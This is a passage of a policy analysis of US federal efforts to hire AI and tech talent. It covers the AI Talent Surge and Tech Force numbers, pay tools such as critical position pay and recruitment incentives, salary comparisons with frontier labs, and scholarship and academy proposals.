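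The target is unclear too. In July 2024 the White House described its 200 hires as nearly halfway to a goal of 500. But the Task Force's 500 were additional people agencies would hire after August 2024. The plans in its table add up to at least 744 hires by September 2025, and 200 is about a quarter of that.

These figures exclude the Defense Department, which told the Task Force that it planned to hire over 2,500 AI and AI-enabling staff by fiscal 2024 and over 9,000 by fiscal 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *Here's how the government's AI and tech hiring surge is going* treats these as separate targets for each year, though the second could be a running total. Either way, the department planned to hire many times more people than all the civilian agencies together. It is the largest federal employer, but its size doesn't fully explain the difference, so it was probably using a much broader definition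 of an AI job.

The civilian counts are also uncertain. Agencies reported their own numbers to the White House, which had told them to hire. The count included lawyers and recruiters if their main duties were important for "successful and responsible AI outcomes".

The Task Force did give a breakdown for the two fellowship programmes, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the US Digital Corps. Of the 86 people the programmes expected to bring in for the surge during 2024, it classed 35 as AI-specific and 51 as AI-enabling. If the first 172 hires split the same way, about 70 of them were AI specialists. That is only a guess, because the agencies may have hired a quite different mix of people than the fellowships did.

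The starting date also makes the surge look more successful than it was. The average hire takes 101 days, so many of the people who started work in November and December 2023 must have applied before President Biden signed the order, and agencies would have hired some of them without it.

A hiring surge may turn few applicants into employees. The US Digital Service drew 3,109 new applicants, 507 of whom had AI or AI-enabling skills, and hired 23 technologists, or one for every 135 applicants. The Task Force's count of AI hires up to the end of March includes only one of them, though the office expected to add eight more AI and AI-enabling experts by 1 May.

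This doesn't mean that nearly all the applicants were unsuitable. Someone who applied in February could hardly have started by the end of March, and 23 newcomers were a large intake for an office of about 200 people. The office had 22 applicants with AI-related skills for every technologist of any kind it hired, so the number of funded posts probably limited hiring more than the supply of good candidates did, and more publicity would not have helped much.

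The Department of Homeland Security used direct hire authority to build an AI Corps, with a goal of 50 technologists. It had hired the first 15 by July 2024, according to Federal News Network. That was less than a third of the goal, nine months after the executive order. Some of the hires studied how AI could forecast the effects of supply-chain failures on public safety, and others looked for ways to help investigators of fentanyl trafficking and child exploitation. Outsiders can check hiring for a single team with a fixed target much more easily than a government-wide total.

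### The Tech Force

The Trump administration's staff cuts had put the surge in doubt by February 2025. That December, the administration launched the Tech Force, with a goal of hiring 1,000 technologists. OPM finds and assesses the candidates, while each agency chooses, appoints and manages its own fellows.

Interest was again high, with about 35,000 people interested in the Tech Force and just under 10,000 applying by March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026). By mid-April OPM had put just over 700 people, about 7% of the applicants, on three shared lists. They included 353 software engineers and 201 data scientists, and most of the rest were probably product managers. The lists had 911 names by early June, according to *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026), a memo urging agencies to pick from them. OPM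 describes the Tech Force as a programme for people early in their careers, yet all 911 were candidates for GS-14 posts, a grade usually held by senior specialists.

Getting people from the lists into jobs took much longer. In May, the programme's director, Kevin Hennecken, said about 200 people had been hired but only about 10 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. He expected 300 to 500 to be at work by the end of the summer.

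In June, officials gave different figures for how many people were at work. Hennecken told FedScoop there were about 60. OPM's press secretary said there were 100, with about 250 hired, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers*. The figures may differ because the two spoke at different points in the month, and new people were starting every week.

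On 17 November Scott Kupor, OPM's director, said that "just about 500 engineers" were working for agencies (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026). *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) also reports about 500. Tech Force had therefore reached about half its goal after 11 months.

Most of the causes officials gave for the delay arise after OPM has finished its part. Kupor said in April that human-resources staff need time to issue an offer once an agency has chosen someone. Eric Sidle, the chief information officer at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, praised the candidates and said he would hire 50 to 100 of them if he could. But in May his department was only starting background checks on the people it had selected, because it had needed to overhaul its own hiring process first. In June the Energy Department's chief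 information officer, Dawn Zimmer, complained that bringing new staff on board took a long time even when the Tech Force supplied the candidates.

In his June memo, Kupor listed the obstacles as the availability of interview panels, job classification, confirmation of funding, security checks and onboarding capacity. Classification and funding are odd obstacles, because an agency ought to have a classified and funded post before it asks for candidates. The FAS essay had already warned about this, and recommended that OPM admit agencies to a shared list only if they committed to filling named, funded posts. It also recommended that agencies hold interviews on the same days and let managers make offers within 48 hours. The Tech Force had left interviews and offers to each agency.

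The most contentious explanation is veterans' preference. Pete Waterman directs FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud services for federal use. In July 2026 he complained on LinkedIn that the Tech Force "wouldn't let us look at normal folks" until his office had made offers to all the veterans, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP director put on admin leave after veterans' hiring preference comments*. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, put him on leave. Its head, Edward Forst, said he completely disagreed with remarks that denigrated the preference, and noted that about 30% of the agency's staff were veterans. Waterman returned to work on 27 August, according to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Director Set to Return From Administrative Leave*.

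Forst defended the preference but, in the statement FedScoop quoted, didn't say whether Waterman had described the Tech Force's rule correctly. Waterman's account is plausible, because under the Department of Commerce instructions candidates either pass or fail the interviews, and those who pass go on the list unranked. Under a points system, an outstanding non-veteran can still finish ahead of a veteran who gets extra points, but without scores an agency has no such way to put the non-veteran first. Still, this is one manager's complaint, and we can't infer from it how much time the programme as a whole lost to the rule.

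Responding to doubts about the pace, an OPM spokesperson told FedScoop in November that agencies were "hungry for this talent" and that "we are going to hit our goal". That seems achievable, though not soon. Between June and November the number of people at work grew by roughly 80 to 90 a month. At that rate the Tech Force would reach 1,000 around May 2027, about 17 months after its launch. By then the earliest recruits would have a year left of their two-year terms, and OPM would soon have to hire about 500 people a year to stay at 1,000.

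The Tech Force still compares well with the AI Talent Surge. It put about 500 people to work in 11 months, while the earlier drive brought in about 250 in a year. Its recruits also had to pass a technical test or interview, so probably few of them are lawyers. But OPM was looking for software and data engineers in general, many of whom may never work on AI. The figures don't show which drive added more people who can build or test a model.

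The Tech Force also has versions for single departments. OPM and NASA launched NASA Force in March 2026 to recruit for the space agency. *Pentagon launches 'War Force' campaign in push for software engineers* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Defense Department began recruiting hundreds of software engineers through War Force in July. These are also GS-14 posts, limited to two years. Before the launch, an official in the department's AI office said its main difficulties were bringing people on board and getting them the right security clearances. Kupor said in November that more department-specific campaigns would follow.

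### Telling a real surge from a relabelled one

An administration can announce a hiring surge without hiring anyone extra, by relabeling vacancies that agencies were already filling. The best way to check is to compare hiring with the year before. For the AI Talent Surge, the Task Force reported 172 hires and average growth in applications of 288%, but it gave no earlier hiring figures, so readers can't tell how many of those hires the surge caused.

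Officials may also count people as hired before they start work. In April 2026 Sam Corcos, the Treasury Department's chief information officer, wrote that he had "already recruited over 100 people" from the Tech Force. A month later the programme had about 10 people at work in the whole government. Corcos may have been counting people he had selected, which is a fair measure of his own effort. But the number of people at work is the safest figure to use, because people who have only been selected can't yet do any work and may take other jobs before they start.

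If an agency has a fixed headcount limit, a Tech Force fellow may take the place of a permanent engineer without increasing total staff. The Department of Commerce excludes fellows from its limit to the extent that OPM allows, which is a reasonably good sign. It would be a better sign if the money for their salaries were also new.

Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*, points out that Kupor was promoting technology fellowships, job sites for students and job notices shared by several agencies, all of which the Biden administration had used. This overlap is weaker evidence of relabelling than it might seem, because an old method can still bring in new people and OPM may have become better at using it.

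Overlapping program names are more of a problem, because they make it easy to count the same person twice. War Force is part of the Tech Force, so their totals shouldn't be added together. An administration can also get credit for hiring done under the previous one. In July 2026, Kupor spoke at the graduation of the US Digital Corps' largest class so far (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The fellowship lasts two years, so most of those graduates presumably joined in 2024, during the AI Talent Surge.

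If a surge changes the procedure, hiring should also get faster. Kupor told agencies in June to track selections, offers, refusals and the time to fill posts from the shared lists. With those figures, OPM could compare Tech Force hiring times with the 101-day average and see where candidates were dropping out.

By June 2026, nearly 20,000 IT workers had left the government under the Trump administration, a net loss of about 16,700 after new hiring, according to Federal News Network. The 500 people the Tech Force had put to work by November equal about 3% of that net loss. Many of those who left probably maintained networks or ran help desks, so the comparison overstates the loss of AI expertise, but it is unclear by how much.

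## Paying specialists more

An agency that wants to pay an AI specialist more than the General Schedule normally allows can offer a bonus, request a higher pay scale for the whole occupation, request a higher salary for one critical post, or hire under a separate pay system. All of these options existed before the AI Talent Surge, and agencies have hardly used the most generous ones.

The limits mostly come from the Executive Schedule, the pay table for cabinet secretaries and other senior appointees. In 2026 its top level, level I, is $253,100. Level IV, which normally also caps General Schedule salaries, is $197,200, according to the Federal Register (2026).

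### Bonuses and special rates

The simplest tool is a recruitment incentive, a bonus for a new employee in a post that the agency would otherwise struggle to fill. In return, the employee signs an agreement to stay for up to four years. OPM's *Recruitment and Relocation Incentive Waivers* (2025) gives the usual limit as 25% of annual salary for each year of the agreement, so someone who agrees to stay two years can get half a year's salary. If the agency has a critical need, it can pay 50% for each year, up to one year's salary in total. Relocation incentives, for current employees who have to move, have the same limits.

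Agencies used to need OPM's permission to go above 25%, but since 13 February 2026 they have been able to approve the larger payments themselves. The law doesn't allow OPM to make the same change for retention incentives, which go to employees who might otherwise leave. An agency can usually pay these at up to 25% of salary, and must still ask OPM to pay more.

The need for permission probably did not hold agencies back. OPM gained the power to waive the recruitment and relocation limits in 2005 and received no requests until 2008. By December 2025 it had approved only 15 recruitment waivers and 11 relocation waivers, according to Government Executive (2025). OPM took the few requests as a sign that agencies were using waivers strategically, but it seems at least as likely that many agencies had no money for bigger bonuses or did not know about the waivers.

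One agency asked OPM to allow the larger payments only at agencies with documented critical needs, complaining that it was already "competing with everyone". OPM refused because it thought each agency was the best judge of its own needs.

Special salary rates raise pay for a whole group of jobs. Agencies ask for them in a yearly review and OPM decides which to grant, according to Federal News Network's *OPM asks agencies to review 2024 special salary rates*. OPM (2025) reported approving more than 200 in fiscal 2024.

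These rates help junior staff much more than senior ones, because they can't normally exceed level IV ($197,200). When the government was considering higher pay for IT staff, Federal News Network noted that employees near the top of the scale would get a small raise or none. A special rate could substantially raise the pay of the software engineers the Defense Department recruited in July 2026, who started at $125,776 according to Terrill, but not the pay of a senior researcher already at the limit.

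### Critical position pay

An agency can pay above level IV by using critical position pay, which sets a higher salary for a single post. According to *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (Kupor, 2026), the post must require an extremely high level of expertise and be critical to an important mission, and the agency can pay only as much as it needs to recruit or keep an exceptionally well-qualified person. OPM approves requests after consulting the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office. The law allows no more than 800 such posts across the government at any time.

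OPM loosened its rules on critical pay in August 2026. The old rules normally capped it at level II of the Executive Schedule and allowed level I only in "exceptional circumstances", which the regulations never defined. Level I is now the ordinary maximum, and the director of OPM can approve more.

The old regulations also required the president's written approval for any salary above level I. According to OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), President Bush delegated that decision to the director of OPM in 2006, but OPM did not update its regulations for another twenty years.

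Agencies have made little use of critical pay, and the limit of 800 posts is clearly not the reason. In 2025 OPM had authorised it for 65 posts in 15 agencies, but only nine of those agencies used it, for 25 people in all.

The limit of 800 critical-pay posts may now start to matter. In May 2026 President Trump approved critical pay of up to $400,000 for up to 400 posts in national-security investment programmes. If agencies fill all of those and keep the 65 posts authorised earlier, 335 will be left for all other jobs.

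The investment posts are mainly for people who can negotiate deals in industries such as critical minerals and semiconductors. OPM's director wrote in *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (Kupor, 2026) that no earlier administration had sought approval to pay above level I. The government could make the same case for AI researchers, and Kupor lists "advanced research leaders" among the experts who might qualify.

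The procedure is still demanding. An agency that wants to pay above level I has to supply market data, evidence of its attempts to recruit, and its candidate's qualifications. The higher salary is also less secure than an ordinary one, which a researcher with a competing offer would reasonably consider. OPM reviews the salary every year, and an employee who has been warned that it is temporary can't appeal if the agency reduces it.

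### Separate pay systems

Congress or OPM has allowed some agencies to use their own pay systems instead of the General Schedule. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has a pay-for-performance system with broad salary bands instead of 15 grades. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), a job notice for people to test frontier models, offered $121,785 to $197,200. NIST's system can start a talented young engineer on a higher salary than the General Schedule would, but the top salary in this notice is exactly level IV, so senior researchers had the same ceiling as under the General Schedule.

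| Tool | Ceiling in 2026 | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment or relocation incentive | 25% of salary per year of service, or 50% for a critical need; one year's salary in total | The agency |
| Retention incentive | 25% of salary; more with a waiver | The agency; OPM for a waiver |
| Special salary rate | $197,200 | OPM |
| Critical position pay | $253,100; more with the OPM director's written approval | OPM, after consulting the budget office |
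| NIST's own system, for the CAISI post | $197,200 | NIST |

### What OPM asked Congress for in 2024

OPM's *Civil Service Modernization Legislation for Cyber Workforce Positions* (2024) would have given the agency much more freedom to set pay. OPM could have designed new pay systems for cybersecurity and IT staff, with salaries based on the market and raises based on performance instead of length of service. Pay would normally have been capped at the vice president's salary, then $272,100. For the most critical posts, the cap would have been 150% of level I of the Executive Schedule, or $353,400 in 2023.

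The package also covered some people outside cybersecurity. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force said the package would raise the limits on special rates for science and engineering jobs, on critical position pay and on student loan repayments. It would also have created a bonus for critical skills and let agencies approve larger retention incentives themselves.

In March 2024, no member of Congress had agreed to sponsor OPM's bill, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pitches Congress on a federal cyber workforce revamp* (2024). A Senate committee was reviewing the proposal, but a spokesperson for the Republican majority on the House oversight committee knew of no member who planned to introduce it. An official at the president's budget office called tight agency budgets the "elephant in the room", and OPM's proposal listed the cost of the new pay systems as "TBD".

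Important parts of the package had not become law by 2026. OPM said in December 2025 that the law prevented it from letting agencies waive the limits on retention incentives, a restriction it had asked Congress to change. The changes made so far, to recruitment incentives and critical pay, only required OPM to rewrite its own regulations.

OPM also acknowledged in its 2024 proposal that existing law already allowed special pay systems for any occupation, and that nobody had ever used this power. The approval procedure was cumbersome and the pay limits were lower than OPM wanted, but the unused power makes it harder to blame Congress alone.

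### One researcher, several salaries

An experienced machine-learning researcher could reasonably earn a salary of $400,000 at a frontier lab. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research posts at salaries from roughly $300,000 to more than $500,000, plus shares. The table shows what the same researcher could earn in government. Figures that include a bonus are based on a two-year appointment.

| Employer and terms | Salary plus bonus, per year | Share of the lab salary |
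|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab, without shares | $400,000 | 100% |
| Top of the General Schedule, or of the CAISI post | $197,200 | 49% |
| Top of the General Schedule, with the usual maximum bonus | $246,500 | 62% |
| Top of the General Schedule, with the largest bonus for a critical need | $295,800 | 74% |
| Critical position pay at level I | $253,100 | 63% |
| Critical position pay at the rate allowed for investment staff | $400,000 | 100% |
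| UK AISI, top technical level in 2025 (£145,000) | About $189,000 | 47% |

For someone hired for only two years, the largest recruitment bonus is worth more than critical position pay at level I. The agency can approve the bonus on its own but has to ask OPM for critical pay. The bonus seems underrated for programmes such as the Tech Force, which hire people for two years.

The researcher would have to wait for some of the money, because a separate rule limits most employees' total pay in a calendar year to level I and the agency has to defer anything above that. In May 2024, OPM's acting director told a House committee that this limit made it harder to compete for top talent and asked Congress to repeal it (Shriver 2024, *Shriver Written Testimony*). He also described new rules that would stop agencies from considering a candidate's competing job offer when they set pay. The rules were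 meant to narrow pay gaps between men and women and between racial groups, but they took away an obvious argument for paying a lab researcher more.

The British figure in the table is surprisingly low. It is the top salary in UK AISI's 2025 job notices, which offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 depending on level, converted at $1.30 to the pound. The institute adds a technical allowance to ordinary civil-service pay, and at the highest level the allowance was more than half of the total. It also paid a pension contribution of about 29% of the civil-service part and let staff split their time between office and home.

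UK AISI is larger than CAISI, but evidently not because it pays its best people more in dollar terms. British salaries are generally lower, so £145,000 is more competitive in London than $197,200 is in San Francisco. That advantage is smaller for researchers who could get jobs at Google DeepMind or a US lab's London office.

### Two earlier attempts

The government has already tried a separate pay system for cybersecurity specialists, who are also scarce. In 2014, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) special authority over their pay. The department used it to build the Cybersecurity Talent Management System, which drops the General Schedule's grades and pays people according to their skills. In exceptional cases, it can pay up to 150% of level I of the Executive Schedule, or $379,650 in 2026.

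DHS took seven years to launch the system. It then fell behind its goal of hiring 150 people by the end of fiscal 2022, according to Nextgov/FCW. The shortfall suggests that a higher pay ceiling won't fill posts by itself. It is weaker evidence that pay doesn't matter, because the system had been open for less than a year at the deadline, and a new procedure for assessing candidates is bound to be slow at first. The seven-year delay is more worrying, because if Congress passed a similar law for AI specialists in 2027 and agencies took as long to apply it, they would make their first hires in 2034.

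The Defense Department moved faster with its Cyber Excepted Service, which Congress authorised in late 2015 and the department began to use in 2017. But the new system changed much less, keeping a structure of grades and steps close to the General Schedule. The department also let existing employees choose to transfer, so the service's total membership is a poor measure of recruiting because it includes people who already worked for the department.

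Agencies with special pay systems can also hire staff away from other agencies. Kiran Ahuja, then OPM's director, said that DHS could pay more for cyber talent than other agencies and that "we are competing with ourselves". OPM's 2024 proposal was partly an attempt to stop this by giving all agencies the same powers. Its new critical-pay rules could make the problem worse, because they explicitly let an agency use the higher salary to recruit from another agency. A count of hires under any of these systems should therefore separate people who came from outside the government from those who already worked in it.

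### What research says about higher pay

The best general comparison of federal and private pay comes from the Congressional Budget Office. In April 2024 it compared workers in similar occupations with similar experience, using 2022 data. Federal employees with no more than a high-school education earned 17% more in wages than their private counterparts. Those with a bachelor's degree earned about 10% less, and those with a professional degree or doctorate earned 29% less. Including benefits narrowed the last gap to 22%.

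This supports raising pay for particular specialists rather than the whole workforce. It also suggests frontier AI is unusual. A researcher who leaves a $400,000 job for the top of the General Schedule takes a 51% pay cut, far more than the average gap for people with doctorates. That average includes many kinds of doctor, lawyer and scientist, so it is a poor guide to what CAISI would have to pay.

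An experiment in Mexico provides good evidence that higher pay improves recruiting. In 2011, when the Mexican government was hiring community development workers for poor municipalities, the economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi arranged for randomly chosen recruitment sites to advertise a salary of 5,000 pesos a month while the others advertised 3,750. The higher salary attracted applicants who scored better on an intelligence test and earned more in their existing jobs. They were also at least as motivated to serve the public, contrary to the common worry that higher pay attracts less public-spirited candidates.

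The higher salary also raised the job acceptance rate by about 15 percentage points, and it was especially useful in places where people were reluctant to work.

Applying these numbers to AI researchers would be a mistake. Both Mexican salaries were within the range that applicants might earn elsewhere, but a US agency that raises an offer from $197,200 to $253,100 is still paying far less than the lab, so the raise might change very few minds. The study also measured who applied and who accepted, and couldn't show whether the better-paid recruits did better work. A researcher who leaves a lab may also give up computing power and colleagues, a loss that had no close equivalent in Mexico.

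The experiment's design does point to a weakness in the American approach. In Mexico, everyone saw the higher salary before deciding whether to apply. A US agency usually needs a candidate before it can ask for critical pay above level I, because it has to describe the person it wants to hire. The CAISI notice advertised a maximum of $197,200, and a researcher who ruled the job out because of that figure would never have learned whether OPM might approve more.

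### Is pay the main obstacle?

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence ranked meaningful work and modern tools above pay. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, emphasized pay when he testified to a House committee in July 2026. He said the experts who test AI models are even harder to recruit than other government staff because they could easily earn more at a private company, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted CAISI to attract them for "tours of duty" and said this would take resources.

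These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the commission was writing about digital staff throughout defence and intelligence, while Kratsios was writing about a small group whom the richest AI companies also want to hire. The commission seems to be right about ordinary software engineers, since the Tech Force hires at General Schedule salaries and still attracted far more applicants than it needed. Kratsios's view is more plausible for model testers, because the gap between government and company pay is much larger for them.

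*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, goes further than Kratsios. It claims that federal pay tops out around $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers "even to median AI talent". The comparison with median talent is probably too strong, because the data scientists on the Tech Force's lists had applied to work for much less. But the institute is right that ordinary pay caps are a problem at the top of the market. It proposes a new hiring authority for "Highly Qualified AI Experts".

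Like the commission, Kratsios offered limited evidence. He was answering a congressman's question about whether CAISI had enough money, and he gave no figures on how many candidates had turned CAISI down.

Even if Kratsios is right about pay, a higher legal ceiling wouldn't be enough. Raising the pay of 20 testers from $197,200 to $400,000 would cost about $4.1 million a year, and CAISI's whole budget for fiscal 2026 was $10 million. CAISI could already ask OPM for critical position pay, but it would have to cover the cost itself.

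Better records would help settle the question. Agencies could ask everyone who refuses an offer what they earn, what they would have accepted and whether anything other than pay put them off. That would still miss people who never apply, so someone would also have to survey researchers at the labs. The survey could describe versions of the same government job with different salaries and amounts of computing power, and ask which ones they would take. If the commission is right, a better computing budget should attract more of them than an extra $100,000 in salary.

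A real test would be more convincing, because people often say they would take a job and then don't. With OPM's approval in advance, CAISI could advertise some posts at the usual maximum salary and similar ones at $300,000, then compare who applied and who accepted. The law might make this awkward, since it allows critical pay only as far as necessary. The office would also need vacancies. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the office's new name, listed six teams on 30 September 2026, and none was hiring.

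## Training specialists through academies and scholarships

The government can pay for a student's education in return for several years of work, rather than bidding for people who already have expensive skills. The military academies recruit officers this way, and the NSCAI wanted a similar academy for civilian technologists. Congress chose to fund scholarships at existing universities instead.

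### The proposed academy

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed a US Digital Service Academy, an accredited university run by a new independent agency with government and private funding. Students would pay nothing for tuition, room or board, and would then owe five years of civilian service in any federal department.

Students at the proposed academy could take degrees in subjects such as AI, computer science, cybersecurity, biology and mathematics, and combine them with the humanities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They would do internships in government and at technology companies, and start applying for a security clearance in their second year. The commission decided against training military officers at the new academy, partly because the existing academies already produced about 200 graduates a year in similar fields.

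Graduates would start at GS-7 and could reach GS-11 during their five years, which is modest pay for a well-trained computer scientist. In October 2021, two participants in a discussion about the academy said that GS-9 was the lowest grade for digital staff, according to GAO's *Digital Services* (2021). If they were right, graduates would have started below all other digital staff.

The first class would have had about 500 students. If later classes were the same size and everyone served the full five years, about 2,500 graduates would eventually be serving at any one time. One participant in GAO's discussion said that a single agency had more than 2,000 vacancies requiring digital skills.

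### What Congress enacted

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, and Mike Rogers, the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, supported a civilian academy. Gillibrand said she had secured provisions in the fiscal 2022 defence policy law requiring the secretary of defense to assess whether one was feasible, according to Government Executive's *Gillibrand Ditches Military-Services Style Cyber Academy Idea for DOD Scholarship Program* (2022).

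She also asked GAO to gather the views of technology leaders. GAO held a half-day online meeting with 15 people. None of them came from the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, although the commission had been most worried about shortages there. The participants thought an academy could help, but some suggested that master's degrees might suit agencies better than undergraduate ones. They also warned that agencies close to their headcount limits would have no room for the graduates. At one agency, most of the people hired for AI posts had left because the agency had no projects or equipment ready for them.

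IEEE-USA, a professional association for engineers, later wrote that GAO had endorsed the academy. In fact GAO only reported what the participants said.

By December 2022 Gillibrand had dropped the campus in favour of scholarships, and that version became law the same month. The resulting Department of Defense Cyber Service Academy is a scholarship programme, despite its name. The Rochester Institute of Technology's student guide, *Department of Defense Cyber Service Academy*, describes it as the department's old Cyber Scholarship Program under a new name.

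Under the law, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Cyber Scholarship Program*, the Defense Department pays a student's educational expenses, room and board for up to five years. The graduate then works for the department or an intelligence agency for as long as the scholarship lasted. Eligible subjects include AI and machine learning, but a graduate can't meet the obligation by working at the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Congress therefore adopted the commission's idea of trading education for service, but only for defence and intelligence.

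The programme's size is uncertain. Its sponsors hoped for as many as 500 graduates a year. Since fiscal 2026 the law has required at least 1,000 scholarships a year, unless the secretary of defense tells Congress that fewer are enough. The DOD Chief Information Officer's Office reported in *Cyber Scholars Converge on Washington, Prepare to Defend the Nation's Digital Frontlines* (2025) that 50 scholars attended an orientation in July 2025. Some scholars may not have attended, but reaching 1,000 awards a year would probably still require a large expansion.

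### Cheaper ways to train people

The National Science Foundation has run a similar scheme, the CyberCorps Scholarship for Service, since 2000. By late 2022 it had placed over 4,500 people in federal, state and local government organisations, or roughly 200 a year. MeriTalk reported that Mignon Clyburn, an NSCAI commissioner, told a House panel in September 2020 that existing programmes would not bring in enough digital talent. CyberCorps was small, but Congress could have enlarged it without building a university.

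CyberCorps gives undergraduates free tuition and a stipend, which was $25,000 a year when IEEE-USA described the programme after the 2022 law. A three-year scholarship would cost $75,000 plus tuition, which varies widely between universities. The commission wanted $40 million over two years just to prepare for the academy, according to Federal News Network, or $80,000 for each member of a first class of 500. Later classes would spread that cost over more students, but the government would also have to pay to run a campus.

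Students at the academy would have owed five years of service for four years of study, while scholars in the Defense Department's programme owe one year for each year of support.

The number of people placed doesn't show how many stayed after completing their service. One participant in GAO's discussion said employees on fixed terms had left for better-paid industry jobs when their terms ended, and scholarship holders can do the same. The 2022 law requires the Defense Department to publish how long its scholars stay, along with their placement rates and salaries. Those figures would be much more useful than the total number of awards.

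The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised a separate scholarship for AI students but didn't provide money for it, and in April 2024 the AI and Tech Talent Task Force was still hoping for funds. In July 2026 OPM instead directed agencies to CyberAICorps, a scholarship for students who combine AI with cybersecurity. It appears to be CyberCorps with a broader curriculum. Its graduates should be useful for protecting AI systems from attack, but may be less useful to an agency that needs a statistician to check a benefits model.

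The US Digital Corps pays no tuition because it hires people who have already finished their training, so an agency gets some work for its money from the start. But the corps can only compete for technologists whom others have trained, and doesn't increase their number.

Agencies can also train the people they already have. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) asked for $5 million for the first year of the Army's AI and data science training, plus $10 million each for an Air Force digital university and a program to teach Air Force personnel to code. The $25 million total is less than the academy would have spent on preparation. The commission also supported a Navy community college that would teach 40,000 people entirely online.

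Existing employees know their agency's work, and some already have clearances. A short course could teach a contracting officer which questions to ask a vendor, but it is unlikely to prepare a budget analyst to test a frontier model. Clyburn wanted training for technical specialists, senior and junior leaders, ordinary users, and support staff in areas such as purchasing, according to GovCIO Media's *AI Commission Pushes for Digital Workforce Reform*.

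### How long the first graduates would take

If Congress had created the academy in 2021 and preparations had taken two years, the first students would have started in 2023 and graduated in 2027. That matches the date the commission gave in 2020, according to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO leads federal tech college initiative*. On the same schedule, if Congress passed the law in 2027, the first students would graduate in 2033.

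Even this timeline may be optimistic, because by March 2021 the commission expected the first class to enrol three to five years after Congress authorised the academy, Federal News Network reported. A scholarship can produce graduates sooner because it can go to students already partway through a degree. The Defense Department's scheme accepts undergraduates entering their third year, who can start work two years later.

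| Route | First graduates if Congress acted in 2021 | First graduates if Congress acts in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Academy with two years of preparation | 2027 | 2033 |
| Academy with three to five years of preparation | 2028–2030 | 2034–2036 |
| New scholarship for third-year students, with two years of preparation | 2025 | 2031 |
| More awards from an existing scholarship, starting with third-year students | 2023 | 2029 |

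Robert Work, the commission's vice-chairman, said in 2021 that the academy might take a year to set up and would help the government become "AI-ready by 2025". But the degree would take four years, so even with only a year of preparation, the first students would not have graduated until 2026.

Those graduates would also be beginners. The class of 2033 could reach GS-11 by 2038, while senior specialists are usually at GS-13 or above. An academy founded in 2027 would therefore be unlikely to supply many senior people before about 2040, which would be too late if the shorter forecasts for AGI are right.

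### When the government stops hiring

Scholarships in return for service depend on the government having jobs for graduates. President Trump froze most civilian hiring from January to October 2025, while agencies were also cutting staff. CyberCorps graduates faced repaying their scholarships if they didn't find qualifying jobs, but federal agencies mostly could not hire them. State and local governments could hire some of them.

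Hiring remained restricted after that. OPM and the president's budget office told agencies to justify every position against the administration's priorities and to limit new hires until they had approved staffing plans, according to ExecutiveGov.

Under the Defense Department's scholarship program, someone who defaults before completing a year of service owes the whole scholarship, plus interest from the date of the award. After one year of a two-year obligation, the debt falls to half. The law makes graduates liable if they fail to meet the obligation, and has no explicit exception for a hiring freeze. The department can write more lenient terms into its regulations, and the law's reporting rules imply that it will release some students from their obligations.

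Students considering a scholarship now have good reason to worry about another hiring freeze. The government could reassure them by promising to cancel the debt of anyone it can't place in a job. In normal years this would cost very little.

By April 2026, OPM was recruiting CyberCorps participants for new cybersecurity posts in the Tech Force, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Opens Applications for New Cybersecurity Role*. These posts last two years, so a graduate who owes three years of service would need an extension or another job afterward.

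### The early-career target

On 30 July 2026, OPM told agencies that at least 33% of their external hires in fiscal 2027 should be people early in their careers, including recent graduates, interns and other entry-level workers. Agencies must reserve posts and salary money for these hires and report progress every quarter. An agency that expects to miss the target must explain why and how it will catch up.

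OPM told agencies to say which technical posts they would fill through CyberAICorps and to name a contact for the programme. This could help scholarship holders considerably, because an agency that has set aside a funded post is less likely to turn a graduate away for lack of money.

But OPM did not say how many of the early-career hires must be technical, so an agency could meet the target by hiring clerks. It could also raise the percentage by hiring fewer experienced people, without hiring more graduates.

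In March 2026, Kupor said that about 7% of federal employees were under 30, according to Newsmax's *Trump Admin Pushes New Federal Hiring for Tech, Health Roles* (2026). In WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026), he instead used 7% for the share with five to seven years of work experience, compared with 22% in the rest of the American workforce. That range is an odd measure of early-career staff, since most recent graduates have less experience.

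The target will change the government's age profile slowly. The administration hired about 123,000 people between January 2025 and March 2026. A third of that is 41,000, or about 2% of a workforce of two million, and some of those hires were surely young already.

OPM's outreach has also been limited. In October 2026 it promoted a virtual "hire-palooza" for early-career candidates, but only people already in the federal hiring process could attend. Newhouse (2026) reports in *OPM touts ‘hire-palooza’ event for early-career employees* that a good-government group criticised OPM for giving limited information about the event.

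### Whether the skills would last

The long delay makes it hard to decide what an academy should teach. A student who enrolled in 2029 would graduate in 2033 and owe service until 2038. The commission chose its list of majors in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. The list included software engineering, and AI tools can now do much of the work that employers used to give new programmers. The government could train people for jobs that no longer exist by the time they graduate.

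Supporters of an academy can reply that judgment and knowledge of government stay useful longer than particular technical skills. The participants in GAO's discussion wanted digital staff to be able to negotiate data-sharing agreements, recognise possible bias in data and understand how government timelines work. An official would still have to persuade another agency to sign a data-sharing agreement even if an AI system drafted it well.

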